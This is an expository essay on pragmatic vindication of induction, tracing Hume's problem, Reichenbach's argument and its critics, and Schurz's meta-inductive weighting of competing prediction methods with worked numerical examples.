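# Pragmatic vindication and meta-induction as ways of choosing among reasoning methods

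## The problem of justifying a way of reasoning

Pragmatic vindication defends a method of reasoning by arguing that someone who wants a certain result has no better means of getting it. The defence does not derive the method from a more basic principle, and it need not show that the method usually gives the right answer. Hans Reichenbach defended induction along these lines in the 1930s. Induction is the practice of projecting what one has observed onto what one has not. Gerhard Schurz has since rebuilt the defence around meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of competing methods and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. He calls induction about events themselves, such as sunrises or coin tosses, object-induction.

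Both men were answering an argument of David Hume's, and their answers make little sense without it.

### Hume's circle

The conclusion of a deductive argument adds nothing to what its premises already contain, so it must be true if they are. The conclusion of an inductive argument goes further. People conclude from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they could accept that every past sunrise took place and deny that tomorrow's will, without contradiction. In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, Salmon (1957) counts any non-deductive inference to a matter of fact as inductive. Many rules fit that description, including some on which the past is irrelevant to the future, so for Salmon the problem is why we should use one rule rather than another.

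Hume's eighteenth-century argument makes the choice of a reasoning method look impossible to defend. Anyone who infers tomorrow's sunrise from earlier ones assumes that nature will carry on as before, at least in the respects that matter. Logic cannot establish this assumption, because a world that changes its course overnight involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because experience covers only what has already happened, and extending it to the future requires the same assumption. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume’s Problem of Induction* quotes Hume's remark that arguing for the assumption from experience "must be evidently going in a circle".

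Hume was comfortable with inductive practice and even drew up rules for telling good causal inferences from bad ones, as *The Problem of Induction* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had left behind a problem of how to justify induction. Later philosophers were more troubled by it. Bertrand Russell thought that if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*.

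### Why a good record does not settle it

The natural defense of induction is circular, because it uses induction to infer from a long record of success that induction will probably go on succeeding.

The philosopher Max Black thought that this circle was harmless. His rule allowed an argument from "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B" to "probably the next A will be B". He applied it to its own record, arguing that most uses of the rule have succeeded, so the next use will probably succeed. Black did not think this trivial, because further uses of the rule could have failed. Since failures would have counted against the rule, he argued, successes must count in its favour.

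Salmon answered by building the same argument for the opposite rule. Counter-induction, roughly stated, goes from "most As examined have not been B" to "probably the next A will be B". Suppose people have tried both rules on the same hundred occasions, and induction gave the right prediction ninety times and counter-induction ten. The inductive reasoner infers from induction's successes that it will succeed next time, while the counter-inductive reasoner infers from counter-induction's failures, by the only rule she accepts, that it will succeed next time. Both start from true premises and follow their own rule. Yet the rules almost always give contrary predictions from the same evidence, so at least one of the two conclusions is false. Neither argument would help someone decide which rule to adopt.

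Salmon thought the fault lay in the word "support", because anyone who treats past successes as evidence of further success already accepts the rule in question. A sceptic could conclude from the same ninety successes that induction was due to fail.

Defenders of the self-supporting argument have a reply that deserves some weight. Richard Braithwaite distinguished an argument that lists its conclusion among its premises, which is worthless, from a rule-circular argument, which uses a rule to reach a conclusion about that rule. Black's argument is rule-circular, but so is any defense of our most basic sources of knowledge. Nobody can argue for a basic law of logic without using logic, or test memory without remembering how the tests came out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends that people trust their basic rules until those rules are shown to be unreliable, and adds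 that counter-induction has been shown to be unreliable, since it has typically led to false conclusions.

That is a reasonable account of why someone who already reasons inductively may continue to do so, but it is less helpful for choosing among methods. A record of false conclusions is evidence against a rule only if past failure is a sign of future failure, which the counter-inductive reasoner denies. The presumption of innocence also protects whichever rules a person starts with. This hardly matters when nearly everyone starts with the same rules, but when people start with different rules, the presumption doesn't help them choose.

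The dispute reflects a more general puzzle, the problem of the criterion. We would like to judge methods by whether they give the right answers, but we already need a good method to recognise the right answers. Suppose a woman claims to know something and names the criterion she relied on, and a sceptic asks how she knows that the criterion is good enough. She can support it with a second criterion, the second with a third, and so on without end. She can cite the original criterion in its own defence. Or she can assert that it is good enough without giving a reason. The puzzle rarely causes trouble in weather forecasting, because people who disagree about how to forecast can still agree on whether it rained, but philosophers who disagree about how to do philosophy have no obvious shared check of this kind.

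### Validation and vindication

One response to Hume is that he asked for something senseless. P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1952 that to justify an inference is to show that it conforms to accepted standards. He held that we can judge particular inductions by the standards of induction, but that induction as a whole has no further standards to meet, and that proportioning belief to evidence is simply what "being reasonable" means. Salmon rejected this view because, if the standards have no defence, nobody could point to a mistake made by someone who adopted different ones, and empirical knowledge would rest on convention.

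Herbert Feigl, a founder of the Vienna Circle, thought that Strawson was right about one sense of "justify", validation, but had overlooked another, vindication. To validate an inference is to show that an accepted rule covers it, and to validate a rule is to derive it from other accepted rules or principles. To vindicate a rule, a policy or an act is to show that it is well suited to achieving a certain end. The most basic rules can't be validated, because there are no more basic ones to derive them from, but one can still try to vindicate them by asking what they are good for.

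Feigl had already laid the groundwork in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction* (1934), which argued that the principle of induction is not a proposition. If it were a claim about the world, it would itself need inductive support. Feigl instead treated it as a rule of procedure, which is neither true nor false but can serve its purpose well or badly. In a closing note, he observed that Reichenbach had just reached essentially the same solution after long attempts to base induction on probability.

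Modus ponens, the deductive rule that lets one pass from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", can be vindicated. Its purpose is never to lead from truths to a falsehood, and checking the cases shows that it never does, because Q is true whenever both premises are true. But vindications themselves use reasoning, in this case deduction, so they offer nothing to a person who doubts deduction as well. Salmon accepted this, but argued that deduction is available before one has any empirical knowledge, and that there is nothing improper about using a justified method to examine one whose justification is still in question.

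The distinction also answers critics who said that asking for a justification of induction amounts to asking whether it is reasonable to be reasonable. Feigl's *On the vindication of induction* (1961) replies that "reasonable" is ambiguous. It can mean following the accepted canons of evidence or choosing what best serves one's ends, and whether the first is a case of the second is a real question. The two may always coincide, but as Salmon said, someone would have to show that they do.

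Vindication justifies a method as a means to an end, so it gives people who do not want that end no reason to use the method. For induction the end seems easy to name, since nearly everybody wants true predictions. Salmon warned against replacing this end with one that is easier to reach. If the aim were to have "reasonable" beliefs, defined as beliefs with inductive support, induction would succeed by definition, and its users would gain only the right to call themselves reasonable.

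### Reliability and optimality

But if the end is true prediction, Hume's argument seems to apply again, because showing that induction serves that end seems to require showing that it will succeed. Reichenbach (1938), in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his book *Experience and Prediction*, replied that Hume had "demanded too much". A proof of success would be enough to justify a method, but a method can be justified without one.

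Reichenbach gives the example of a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody can tell him whether there are any fish. Reichenbach advises him to cast the net anyway, because he may catch something if he casts it and is certain to catch nothing if he does not. The man would have no reason to cast if he knew the water was empty, but not knowing whether he will succeed is different from knowing that he will fail.

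The example shows how limited this sort of justification is, since the fisherman has a good reason to cast his net even though he has no reason to expect a catch. His only alternative is also to do nothing. If a different net were available, the reason for trying would not help him choose between the two. Reichenbach's other example covers all the alternatives. A physician tells a gravely ill patient that she does not know whether an operation will save him, but that if anything can, an operation will. However, she knows this from medical experience, and so from induction, as Reichenbach admitted. A defence of induction itself would have to establish the corresponding claim by deduction alone.

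Hume asked for what Schurz calls a reliability justification, an argument that a method will succeed more often than some threshold, such as chance. Reichenbach offered what Schurz calls an optimality justification, an argument that a method will do at least about as well as every available alternative, even if all of them do badly. A method can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose three tipsters each try to pick the winner in races of four horses, where blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. If they are right in 80, 60 and 30 per cent of races, all three beat chance, but only the first is the best. If they are right in 12, 10 and 9 per cent, the first is still the best of the three, but a gambler would do better by guessing blindly.

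Hume's argument counts against any attempt to prove in advance that a method is reliable. The world may be so disorderly that no method predicts it, and nobody can rule this out without assuming something about the unobserved. This possibility is compatible with the claim that a method is optimal, because in such a world the other methods fail too. Salmon argued against Black that a critic could refute the optimality claim only by describing a possible world in which induction fails and some other method works. Reichenbach believed that no such world exists, at least for the straight rule, which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency.

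### Three views of how to do philosophy

The methods discussed so far are for finding out about the world, but philosophers also disagree about the methods of philosophy. A metaphilosophy is a view of what philosophy aims at, which methods serve that aim and what counts as progress. Three simplified examples are enough for most purposes, and a puzzle will help illustrate them. A man glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and forms the correct belief that it is three o'clock. Does he know the time?

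On the case-based view, philosophers test theories against considered judgements about cases like this one. Most people who think it over say that the man does not know. This counts against any theory of knowledge that implies he does, although people may revise the judgement instead if the theory has enough other merits. Nelson Goodman described the justification of induction and deduction in much this way. On his account, a rule is acceptable if it fits the inferences people actually make, and an inference is correct if it fits accepted rules. Goodman acknowledged that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

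The naturalist view treats philosophy as continuous with empirical science. The logical empiricists, including Feigl, wanted to understand philosophy as "part of the scientific enterprise", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism*. A naturalist wants to know how people and animals pick up and store information, and treats the common verdict on the stopped clock as a fact about human psychology that needs explaining. If the best explanation gives no reason to trust the verdict, the naturalist won't rely on it.

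On the engineering view, philosophy should improve concepts for a purpose. A philosopher would ask what people need a concept of knowledge for, perhaps to identify reliable informants, and adjust the concept until it serves that purpose well. Reichenbach took a similar approach when he replaced the vague aim of foreseeing the future with a precise mathematical one. Black objected that Reichenbach was redefining scientific method for his own purposes, but on the engineering view such redefinition is acceptable if the purposes are good.

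Working philosophers mix these approaches freely, and on many questions all three would lead to the same answer. Where they differ, a defender of any of them can support it by its own standard. The case-based philosopher points to widely shared judgements about which works of philosophy were good, the naturalist asks for evidence about which methods have settled questions, and the engineer asks what people want philosophy to do. In *De principiis non disputandum…?* (1981; first published in 1950), Feigl could count on "almost complete unanimity" about the criteria for ordinary factual knowledge, but there is no such agreement about the criteria for good philosophy.

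This disagreement matters in practice to developers of AI systems that do philosophy. Training such a system involves deciding which arguments to reward, and whether an answer that overrides a common judgement, or changes the meaning of a word in the question, is a success or a mistake. If the developer doesn't make these decisions, they will depend on the habits of the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers.

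## Reichenbach's argument that induction works if anything does

Reichenbach argued that there is no possible world in which induction fails and some other method succeeds. Whether he was right depends on what counts as success, and he gave more than one answer.

### The straight rule and Salmon's table

Suppose someone keeps a weather diary in a town where a dry day follows every two days of rain. Each evening she calculates the fraction of days so far that were rainy. Over the first ten days she gets 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.67, 0.71, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.70. If she follows the straight rule, she uses the latest figure as her estimate of how often it rains in the long run. Her estimates jump about at first, but the jumps shrink, and from the 66th day on her estimates stay within 0.01 of two thirds.

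Suppose the limiting frequency of rain in a town is two thirds. Let f_n be the frequency of rain over the first n days. The frequencies have a limit p if, for any margin ε > 0, there is a day after which f_n always stays between p − ε and p + ε. The straight rule's estimate after n days is f_n, so the estimates approach p whenever the frequencies do. This proof holds whatever causes the rain and however long the frequencies take to settle.

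In some sequences the frequency never settles. A second town might have one day of rain, then two dry days, then four days of rain, then eight dry days, with each spell lasting twice as long as the one before. The frequency of rain is exactly one third at the end of every dry spell and a little over two thirds at the end of every rainy spell after the first, so it keeps swinging between the two. Because there is no limiting frequency in this town, neither a diarist nor anyone else can find it.

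Salmon presented the argument as a table, in which a uniform world is one where the frequencies have limits. Schurz (2021) reproduces the table in *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction*, with a question mark in the cell where the argument can fail.

| | Uniform world | Non-uniform world |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Success | Failure |
| Any other method | Success or failure | Failure (?) |

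If the marked cell is right, nobody can lose by choosing induction, whichever column describes the real world. The cell is right if success means finding a limiting frequency, but wrong if it means predicting events. Someone who notices the doubling in the second town can predict every later spell perfectly, although the frequencies have no limit. Herz raised this kind of objection in 1936. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers it the most destructive of the many objections to Reichenbach's argument.

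Two columns may also be too few because, as Salmon himself pointed out, uniformity is a matter of degree. In *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, Shaffer (2017) rebuilds the argument with a measure of uniformity that runs from 0 to 1. But he compares induction only with other rules for inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. The rebuilt argument doesn't cover a person who simply sees the future, because she isn't following such a rule.

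Reichenbach states the argument most fully in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Schurz finds three versions of it there: induction is the best way to predict events, the best way to find limiting frequencies, or a way to test rival predictors. Schurz thinks that Reichenbach switched between them when he met difficulties, without saying so.

### Induction as the best predictor

Reichenbach wrote that people applying probability care only about finite sequences, because these cover everything the human race could ever observe. On this version of the argument, a good method predicts what will happen.

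The objection is that a clairvoyant could do better. Suppose a fair coin lands heads and tails in no discernible order. An inductivist who has watched thousands of tosses knows that about half come up heads, but she will be right only about half the time whatever she predicts. A clairvoyant could call every toss correctly. The clairvoyant would also do better at predicting groups of tosses. If the inductivist predicts that half of the next ten will be heads, her typical error will be about 0.16, while the clairvoyant's will be zero. The coin has a limiting frequency, so this world is uniform in one sense, but induction is no better than blind guessing for predicting tosses.

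Reichenbach had to take the possibility of a clairvoyant seriously, because he needed a proof that holds in every possible world, and a world with a clairvoyant involves no contradiction. Clairvoyants seem fanciful because of long experience with people who claimed the gift and lacked it, but a defence of induction can't appeal to that experience without arguing in a circle.

Reichenbach's way out was to change the definition of success.

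### Induction as the way to find limits

Reichenbach's *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an excerpt from his 1938 book, replaces the aim of foreseeing the future with that of finding series of events whose frequencies converge toward a limit. He thought the new aim was broader. Someone who knows for certain that B follows A knows a limiting frequency of 1, and statistical laws are other limiting frequencies. With this aim, every cell of Salmon's table is correct. In 1949 Reichenbach announced that he had found the answer to Hume's question.

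Schurz objects that Reichenbach changed the aim while claiming only to make it precise. The diarist in the first town can have exactly the right limit, two thirds, and still not know whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. Her neighbour, who has noticed that every third day is dry, is right every day. Predicting single events is also more than the special case in which the limit is 1, since people can still forecast each day's weather in a place where it rains on 70 per cent of days. If the days are independent, they do best by forecasting rain every day, which makes them right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if they forecast rain at random on 70 per cent of days. A forecaster in London would also look at today's weather, which helps a great deal in predicting tomorrow's but has no bearing on the long-run average.

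A second objection is that the frequency may approach its limit too late to be useful. If it rains on each of the first million days and never again, the limiting frequency of rain is 0. On day one million the straight rule estimates it as 1, the largest possible error, and the observations so far give no sign of the mistake. After any number of observations, the estimate can still be this far off. Reichenbach had compared limits to the ideal lines of geometry, which thin pencil lines approximate well enough for practical purposes. Schurz points out that a thin pencil line is already close to the ideal one, whereas the frequency after a million observations may be far from the limit.

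Reichenbach responded with what he called a practical limit, which a sequence has if, after some chosen finite time, the frequency lies within a small margin of a certain value. People can check whether this has happened, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose two forecasters have until day 1,000 to find a practical limit. If one finds it on day 50 and the other on day 900, the first has done better, but Reichenbach's argument does not show that the faster forecaster will be the one using the straight rule.

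Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, is less critical of the appeal to the long run. He argues that it is still rational to use a rule that is certain to find the limit if there is one, and that our never knowing whether we have found it merely reflects the open-endedness of science. This seems fair for a scientific community with no deadline, but it offers little to someone who has to act on an estimate this week. The standard has nevertheless had a lasting influence outside philosophy's debate about Hume. Kelly (1991) reported that Reichenbach's vindication had almost no philosophical following left, but that it had inspired learning theory, which combines his standard of inductive success with techniques from logic and the theory of computation.

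### Rules that converge just as well

Even for people who want only limiting frequencies, the argument doesn't single out the straight rule. Suppose the diarist in the first town starts by adding ten imaginary rainy days and ten imaginary dry days to her records. If it has rained on m of n real days, she estimates (m + 10)/(n + 20) instead of the straight rule's m/n. After ten days, seven of them rainy, her estimate is 0.57 and the straight rule's is 0.70. After 10,000 days, the estimates are 0.666 and 0.667. The imaginary days affect her estimates less as she records more real ones, so her estimates approach the limit whenever there is one. Adding a thousand imaginary days, or a million, would also give a rule that converges.

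Reichenbach knew about these rules, which he described as adding to the observed frequency a correction that shrinks to zero. In 1938 he preferred the straight rule because it carried the smallest risk, though he thought the choice mattered little, since all the rules converge to the same limit. In 1949 he preferred it because it was simpler. Schurz replies that a more complicated rule may get close to the limit sooner. For example, if rain falls on half of all days in the long run, the diarist with the imaginary days is never further from the truth than a follower of the straight rule, and is usually closer.

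Shaffer and Briesen suggest that the other rules depend on the straight rule, because they work only by approaching it. But convergence is symmetrical. If the diarist's estimates and the straight rule's get ever closer to each other, someone who started with her rule could equally say that the straight rule depends on hers.

Sterkenburg uses the rival rules to show that if long-run success were enough to justify a rule's current estimate, every possible estimate would be justified. A rule can give any estimate for the first billion days, such as a 1 per cent frequency of rain in a town where it has rained on most days, and it will still find the limit if it follows the straight rule afterwards.

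In *On vindicating induction* (1963), Salmon tried to exclude the rivals with two further requirements. The normalizing conditions require that estimates, like frequencies, never be negative and add up to one across a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities. The criterion of linguistic invariance requires that estimates not depend on the language used to describe the evidence.

The diarist with the imaginary days might divide rain into drizzle and downpours. If she still added 10 to the count for each kind of day and 20 to the total, her estimates after ten days for drizzle, downpours and dry days would add up to four thirds instead of one. She could avoid this by adding ten imaginary days of each kind, thirty in all. But her estimate for rain of either kind would then rise from 0.57 to 27/40, or about 0.68, although only her categories had changed and not the weather. On the straight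 rule, four days of drizzle and three of downpours give 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to the 0.7 she would have got without the distinction.

The same idea leads to a general argument for the straight rule. Suppose people describe n days so finely that each day's weather has its own word, and that these n words cover every possibility. If the estimate for a word depends only on how many days it applied to, every word must get the same estimate. The estimates add up to one, so each must be 1/n. "Rain" covers m of these words, so its estimate must be m/n, which is the straight rule's estimate.

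This argument assumes that the order of the days makes no difference, and Salmon's two conditions do not obviously guarantee that. A diarist who throws away her first ten days of records and applies the straight rule to the rest satisfies both conditions. Her estimates also converge, but they can differ from the straight rule's for a long time. Ruling out her method requires another condition and a reason to accept it that doesn't come from experience.

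The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised a deeper objection, that the straight rule also violates linguistic invariance. Nelson Goodman had shown, with artificial predicates such as "green until next year and blue afterwards", that the rule yields contradictory estimates if people may describe the evidence however they like. Salmon therefore restricted which predicates the rule could use, and Hitchcock (2017), in *Introductory Essay*, reports that Salmon considered an answer to Goodman a necessary part of his vindication. Skyrms argued that neither Salmon's restriction nor any other ban on strange predicates could prevent the contradictions. If he was right, linguistic invariance can't favour the straight rule over its rivals, because the straight rule violates it too without a workable restriction.

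### Induction as a test of rival predictors

Reichenbach accepted that logic could not rule out a clairvoyant who predicts better than an inductivist, but he thought induction would still be useful if one existed. In Schurz's third version of the argument, people ask the clairvoyant for as many predictions as possible, compare them with what happens, and count the successes. If he is usually right, they infer by induction that he will go on being right. If he is usually wrong, Reichenbach wrote, "we would refuse to consult him further".

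Hitchcock gives the argument in a general form. If any rule has a good record, then the world contains at least one regularity, that the rule's conclusions tend to be true, and induction can detect it. So a world too chaotic for induction would be too chaotic for any other rule. This seems to repair the marked cell of Salmon's table, because induction can find a regularity in a world with a successful clairvoyant. Salmon thought the argument was too vague as it stood.

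Induction also has a different role in this version. In the first two, it competes with the other methods and is supposed to do at least as well as they do. Here it is used to evaluate them, which is possible even if some of them predict events better than the straight rule. Reichenbach more or less admitted this when he wrote that the rule of induction need not be the best method of approximation, but that people can use it to find better ones.

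Skyrms objected that an inductivist could find a good predictor without predicting well himself. Suppose a clairvoyant has called 98 of the last 100 coin tosses correctly. An inductivist who applies the straight rule to her record expects her to be right 98 per cent of the time. If he applies it to the coin, he expects heads half the time. When she calls heads, the first application suggests that heads is nearly certain and the second that it is no likelier than tails. Reichenbach did not explain which one the inductivist should act on. If he relies on the coin's frequencies, he will keep guessing at random even though he knows that she predicts almost perfectly. Sterkenburg also doubts that the straight rule can be applied to both events and predictors in a way that would vindicate it.

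The obvious remedy is for the inductivist to copy the clairvoyant's predictions. Schurz thinks Reichenbach had this in mind, since refusing to consult an unsuccessful soothsayer suggests consulting a successful one. But Reichenbach never tried to show that an inductivist who takes advice will do as well as the advisers. He may not, because he predicts less well while he is still finding out whom to trust, and an adviser may begin to fail as soon as he starts listening. Schurz's own theorems, which concern a way of averaging the advice, are meant to fill this gap.

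### A reason to believe or a reason to bet

Even a repaired version of the argument would not have satisfied Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes. In 1986 he complained that Reichenbach's defence gives no reason to think that inductive conclusions are even likely to be true. He found it hard to see why anyone should count the defence as a solution, since it is, in his words, "quite compatible with the deepest degree of skepticism".

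Reichenbach would have agreed with much of this. He called inductive conclusions posits, meaning that people wager on them without claiming that they are true. Gamblers usually know something about the odds, but a person who posits that a frequency will settle near its present value does not, so he called such a posit blind. Since the rest of science rests on these posits, he concluded that the whole system of knowledge is a blind posit. He did not think that philosophers could justify the widespread belief that induction will succeed, but he was glad that people hold it, because not everyone will act on a principle without believing that it works.

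Sterkenburg argues that the word "pragmatic" makes Reichenbach's defence sound weaker than it is. Reichenbach claimed that induction is guaranteed to succeed wherever success is possible, rather than recommending it for reasons unrelated to truth, such as comfort or ease. If success means accurate prediction, Sterkenburg considers this guarantee an epistemic merit, even though it falls short of reliability.

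BonJour is evaluating the conclusion that it will rain tomorrow, while Sterkenburg is evaluating the method that produced it. A farmer deciding how much to spend on protecting his hay could use a successful vindication to choose a forecast, but not to decide how much confidence to place in it, and so not to decide how much to spend. BonJour is right about that. But Sterkenburg is right that the farmer's reason for choosing the forecast is connected to its chances of being true, as it would not be if he chose it for its pleasant tone.

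Briesen points out that people want to avoid false beliefs as well as acquire true ones, and that they can often suspend judgement. In a world where every method fails, someone who believes nothing about the future makes no mistakes, while the inductivist makes many, so induction is no longer guaranteed to do as well as every alternative. Briesen answers that we have to make predictions to survive, so suspending judgement is often not a real option. He concedes that this reason is practical and that the desire for truth alone doesn't supply it. It applies less to a historian, who can often leave a question open, than to the farmer, who must do something about his hay.

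Sterkenburg's reply also needs a suitable notion of success. If success only means eventually finding a limit, the rules that give absurd estimates for the first billion days are epistemically as good as the straight rule. He therefore looks for guarantees that apply after a finite number of predictions.

### Repairing the argument with the straight rule alone

Several philosophers have tried to complete Reichenbach's project. Clendinnen (1979), in *Inference, practice and theory*, saw good prospects for showing that induction may succeed and that no alternative is a rational way of trying. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, maintained that the project can succeed with some additional considerations, including a crucial one he found in Reichenbach's writings. Briesen's more recent proposal starts from Reichenbach's remarks about testing soothsayers and uses only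 the straight rule.

Briesen calls a method reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8. His argument has the same form as Reichenbach's. If some method is reliable, anyone who applies the straight rule to its record will find the limit of its success rate in the long run. If no method is reliable, nobody can find one, by induction or otherwise. So applying the straight rule to the records of methods, which Briesen calls method induction, is at least as good as any other way of looking for reliable ones.

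The clairvoyant refuted Reichenbach's argument because she could predict events that have no limiting frequency, but Briesen's argument avoids this problem by including her among the methods under test. If she is reliable, her success rate has a limit by definition, and the inductivist will find it. Briesen also avoids Skyrms's objection. Method induction makes no predictions about coin tosses, so he doesn't claim that the inductivist predicts them as well as the clairvoyant does.

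In a second step, people apply method induction in the actual world. Briesen expects them to find scientific methods more reliable than clairvoyants and miracle healers. This step depends on experience, but he denies that it is circular, because people use method induction to support induction about events, and the first step has already defended method induction by logic alone.

If a method's success rate keeps fluctuating between 0.81 and 0.99 and never converges to a limit, the method isn't reliable by Briesen's definition, though most people would be very happy to have it. He could either accept this result or loosen the definition so that a rate that stays within 0.09 of 0.9 counts as settled.

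Briesen claims that his approach has some advantages over Schurz's. It doesn't require people to express every prediction as a number between 0 and 1, it is easier to explain to someone who distrusts science, and it can assess methods that produce general laws. To compare such methods, he would count how many of their laws turn out to be false. This may be difficult, because a counterexample to a false law can take a long time to find, and a method whose laws nobody can yet test would have none shown to be false.

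The more serious problem is that the rival convergent rules return. A woman might treat astrology as the most reliable method until she has checked a billion predictions, and then apply the straight rule to the records. She would identify any reliable method in the long run, as Briesen's inductivist would, but for now she would follow the astrologer. Briesen admits that his second step is in trouble unless something excludes rules like hers. He sees a decisive advantage in Schurz's approach, which also offers guarantees for the short run.

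## How meta-induction weights competing methods

In Schurz's theorem, a meta-inductivist sees the predictions of several methods and averages them, giving more weight to methods with better records. The theorem limits how far her success can fall behind that of the best of these methods, after any number of predictions and whatever the world is like. Reichenbach had no such result for people who take advice from soothsayers.

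The mathematics of meta-induction comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) traces the field's main algorithm to Vladimir Vovk and to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, who introduced it independently. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) analyses such algorithms without assuming anything about how the events arise, as a reply to Hume must. Schurz based his proof on Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006).

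### The prediction game

A prediction game is a repeated forecasting task. In each round, every method in the pool predicts the next event, the meta-inductivist sees these predictions and makes her own, and then the outcome is revealed. Events and predictions are numbers between 0 and 1. An event might be the fraction of the day during which it rained, or 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. In the second case, a prediction of 0.7 favours rain, but less strongly than a prediction of 1.

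The loss measures how far a prediction was from the event. Absolute loss is the distance between them. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a prediction of 0.7 loses 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one. Square loss is the square of that distance, so the same prediction loses 0.09 or 0.49. The score for a round is one minus the loss, and a method's success rate is its average score per round. Regret is how much worse the meta-inductivist has done so far than the best method in the pool. If she has scored 74 points after 100 rounds and the best method has scored 80, her regret is 6 in total, or 0.06 per round.

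The theorem requires the loss to be convex, which means that the loss of the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Suppose two forecasters predict rain with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and it rains. Their square losses are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, but their average prediction of 0.6 has a loss of only 0.16. Under absolute loss, both the average loss and the loss of the average prediction are 0.4, which convexity allows. A rule that assigned a loss of 0 to predictions within 0.2 of the outcome and 1 to all others would not be convex, because the forecasters' average loss would be 0.5 but their average prediction would have a loss of 1.

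The theorem holds for any sequence of events, even one whose frequencies have no limits or one chosen by an adversary who knows every method in the pool. But Schurz compares the meta-inductivist only with methods she has access to, because no method can do as well as every conceivable method in every world. For any method, there is a possible world in which the weather is dry whenever the method predicts 0.5 or more and wet whenever the method predicts less, and some other conceivable method predicts that weather perfectly. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, explains that having access to a method requires knowing what it predicts in each round and keeping a record of its success.

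A predicted event can also cover a longer period. Schurz divides a sequence of days into blocks of, say, 100, and has every method predict the fraction of wet days in the next block. These fractions are Reichenbach's practical limits, so the theorem applies to them too. The meta-inductivist doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster finds them fastest, because she can give more weight to whoever has predicted the blocks best.

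### Why copying the leader fails

The simplest form of meta-induction, which Schurz calls imitate-the-best, is to copy whichever method has the highest success rate so far. It often works well, especially if the leading method is rarely overtaken, but in some worlds it fails completely.

Suppose the pool contains only two methods. Dry always predicts 0 and Wet always predicts 1. The imitator copies whichever method is ahead, or Dry if they are tied. On the first day she copies Dry, and it rains. Wet now leads, so on the second day she copies Wet, and it stays dry. The two are tied again, and if wet and dry days continue to alternate, she will be wrong every day. After 100 days, Dry and Wet will have 50 points each and she will have none.

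If she copies one of the two methods each day, an adversary can make every event the opposite of her prediction, whatever rule she uses to break ties. She is then always wrong, but one of the two methods is right every day, so at least one of them is right at least half the time. An adversary can do the same to any strategy that has to answer 0 or 1, so the theorem depends on her being able to predict values in between.

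Imitation does much better when the pool contains one method for every number between 0 and 1, each of which always predicts its own number, and the loss is square loss. The leader is always the method whose number equals the fraction of wet days so far, so the imitator follows Reichenbach's straight rule. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that her total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The leader may change every day, but successive leaders make almost the same predictions, so copying the wrong one adds very little to her regret.

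### Weighting the methods

The meta-inductivist can avoid the imitator's fate by hedging. If method i has weight w_i and predicts p_i, she predicts

(w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_m p_m) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m),

where m is the number of methods. Schurz calls this attractivity-weighted meta-induction, and there is more than one way of choosing the weights.

The first weights that Schurz discussed depend directly on regret. Each method's weight is the number of points by which it is ahead of the meta-inductivist, or zero if it is not ahead. Suppose that after 20 rounds methods A, B and C have scored 16, 12 and 8 points, and the meta-inductivist has scored 11. A is five points ahead, B is one point ahead, and C is behind, so she gives five sixths of the weight to A, one sixth to B and none to C.

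The other weights are exponential. To see why they might work, suppose that one of eight advisers on yes-or-no questions never makes a mistake, but nobody knows which one. A person can follow the majority and, after each question, dismiss everyone who was wrong. Whenever she makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining advisers were wrong too, so she makes at most three mistakes before only the perfect adviser is left. If no adviser is perfect, she might end up dismissing all of them. To avoid this, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi multiply an adviser's weight by some fraction after each mistake instead of cutting it to zero.

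Schurz's version gives each method the weight

w_i = exp(η × S_i), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)),

where S_i is the method's summed score after n rounds, exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example with A, B and C, m is 3 and n is 20, so η is √(8 × 1.099 / 21), or about 0.65. Only the ratios between the weights matter. B is four points behind A, so its weight is exp(−0.65 × 4), or about 0.075, times A's. Dividing each weight by their total gives the shares in the table, which also supplies some predictions for the next round.

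| Method | Summed score | Weight relative to A's | Share of total weight | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.8 |
| B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.4 |
| C | 8 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The meta-inductivist predicts 0.925 × 0.8 + 0.070 × 0.4 + 0.005 × 0.1, or about 0.77. With the regret-based weights she would predict 0.73. As Sterkenburg points out, the exponential weights are convenient because she can calculate them from the methods' records without knowing her own.

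The learning rate, η, controls how strongly she reacts to differences in score. If it were zero, she would always take a plain average, and if it were enormous, she would be back to copying the leader. Schurz's formula makes η smaller as the game goes on, so a one-point lead counts for less after a thousand rounds than after ten. A method that consistently scores higher still ends up with far more weight. With three methods in the pool, if A keeps scoring 0.8 per round and B keeps scoring 0.6, B's weight after 80 rounds is only about half a per cent of A's. If the better method's success rate were only 0.01 higher, it would need about 10,000 rounds to gain twenty times the other's weight.

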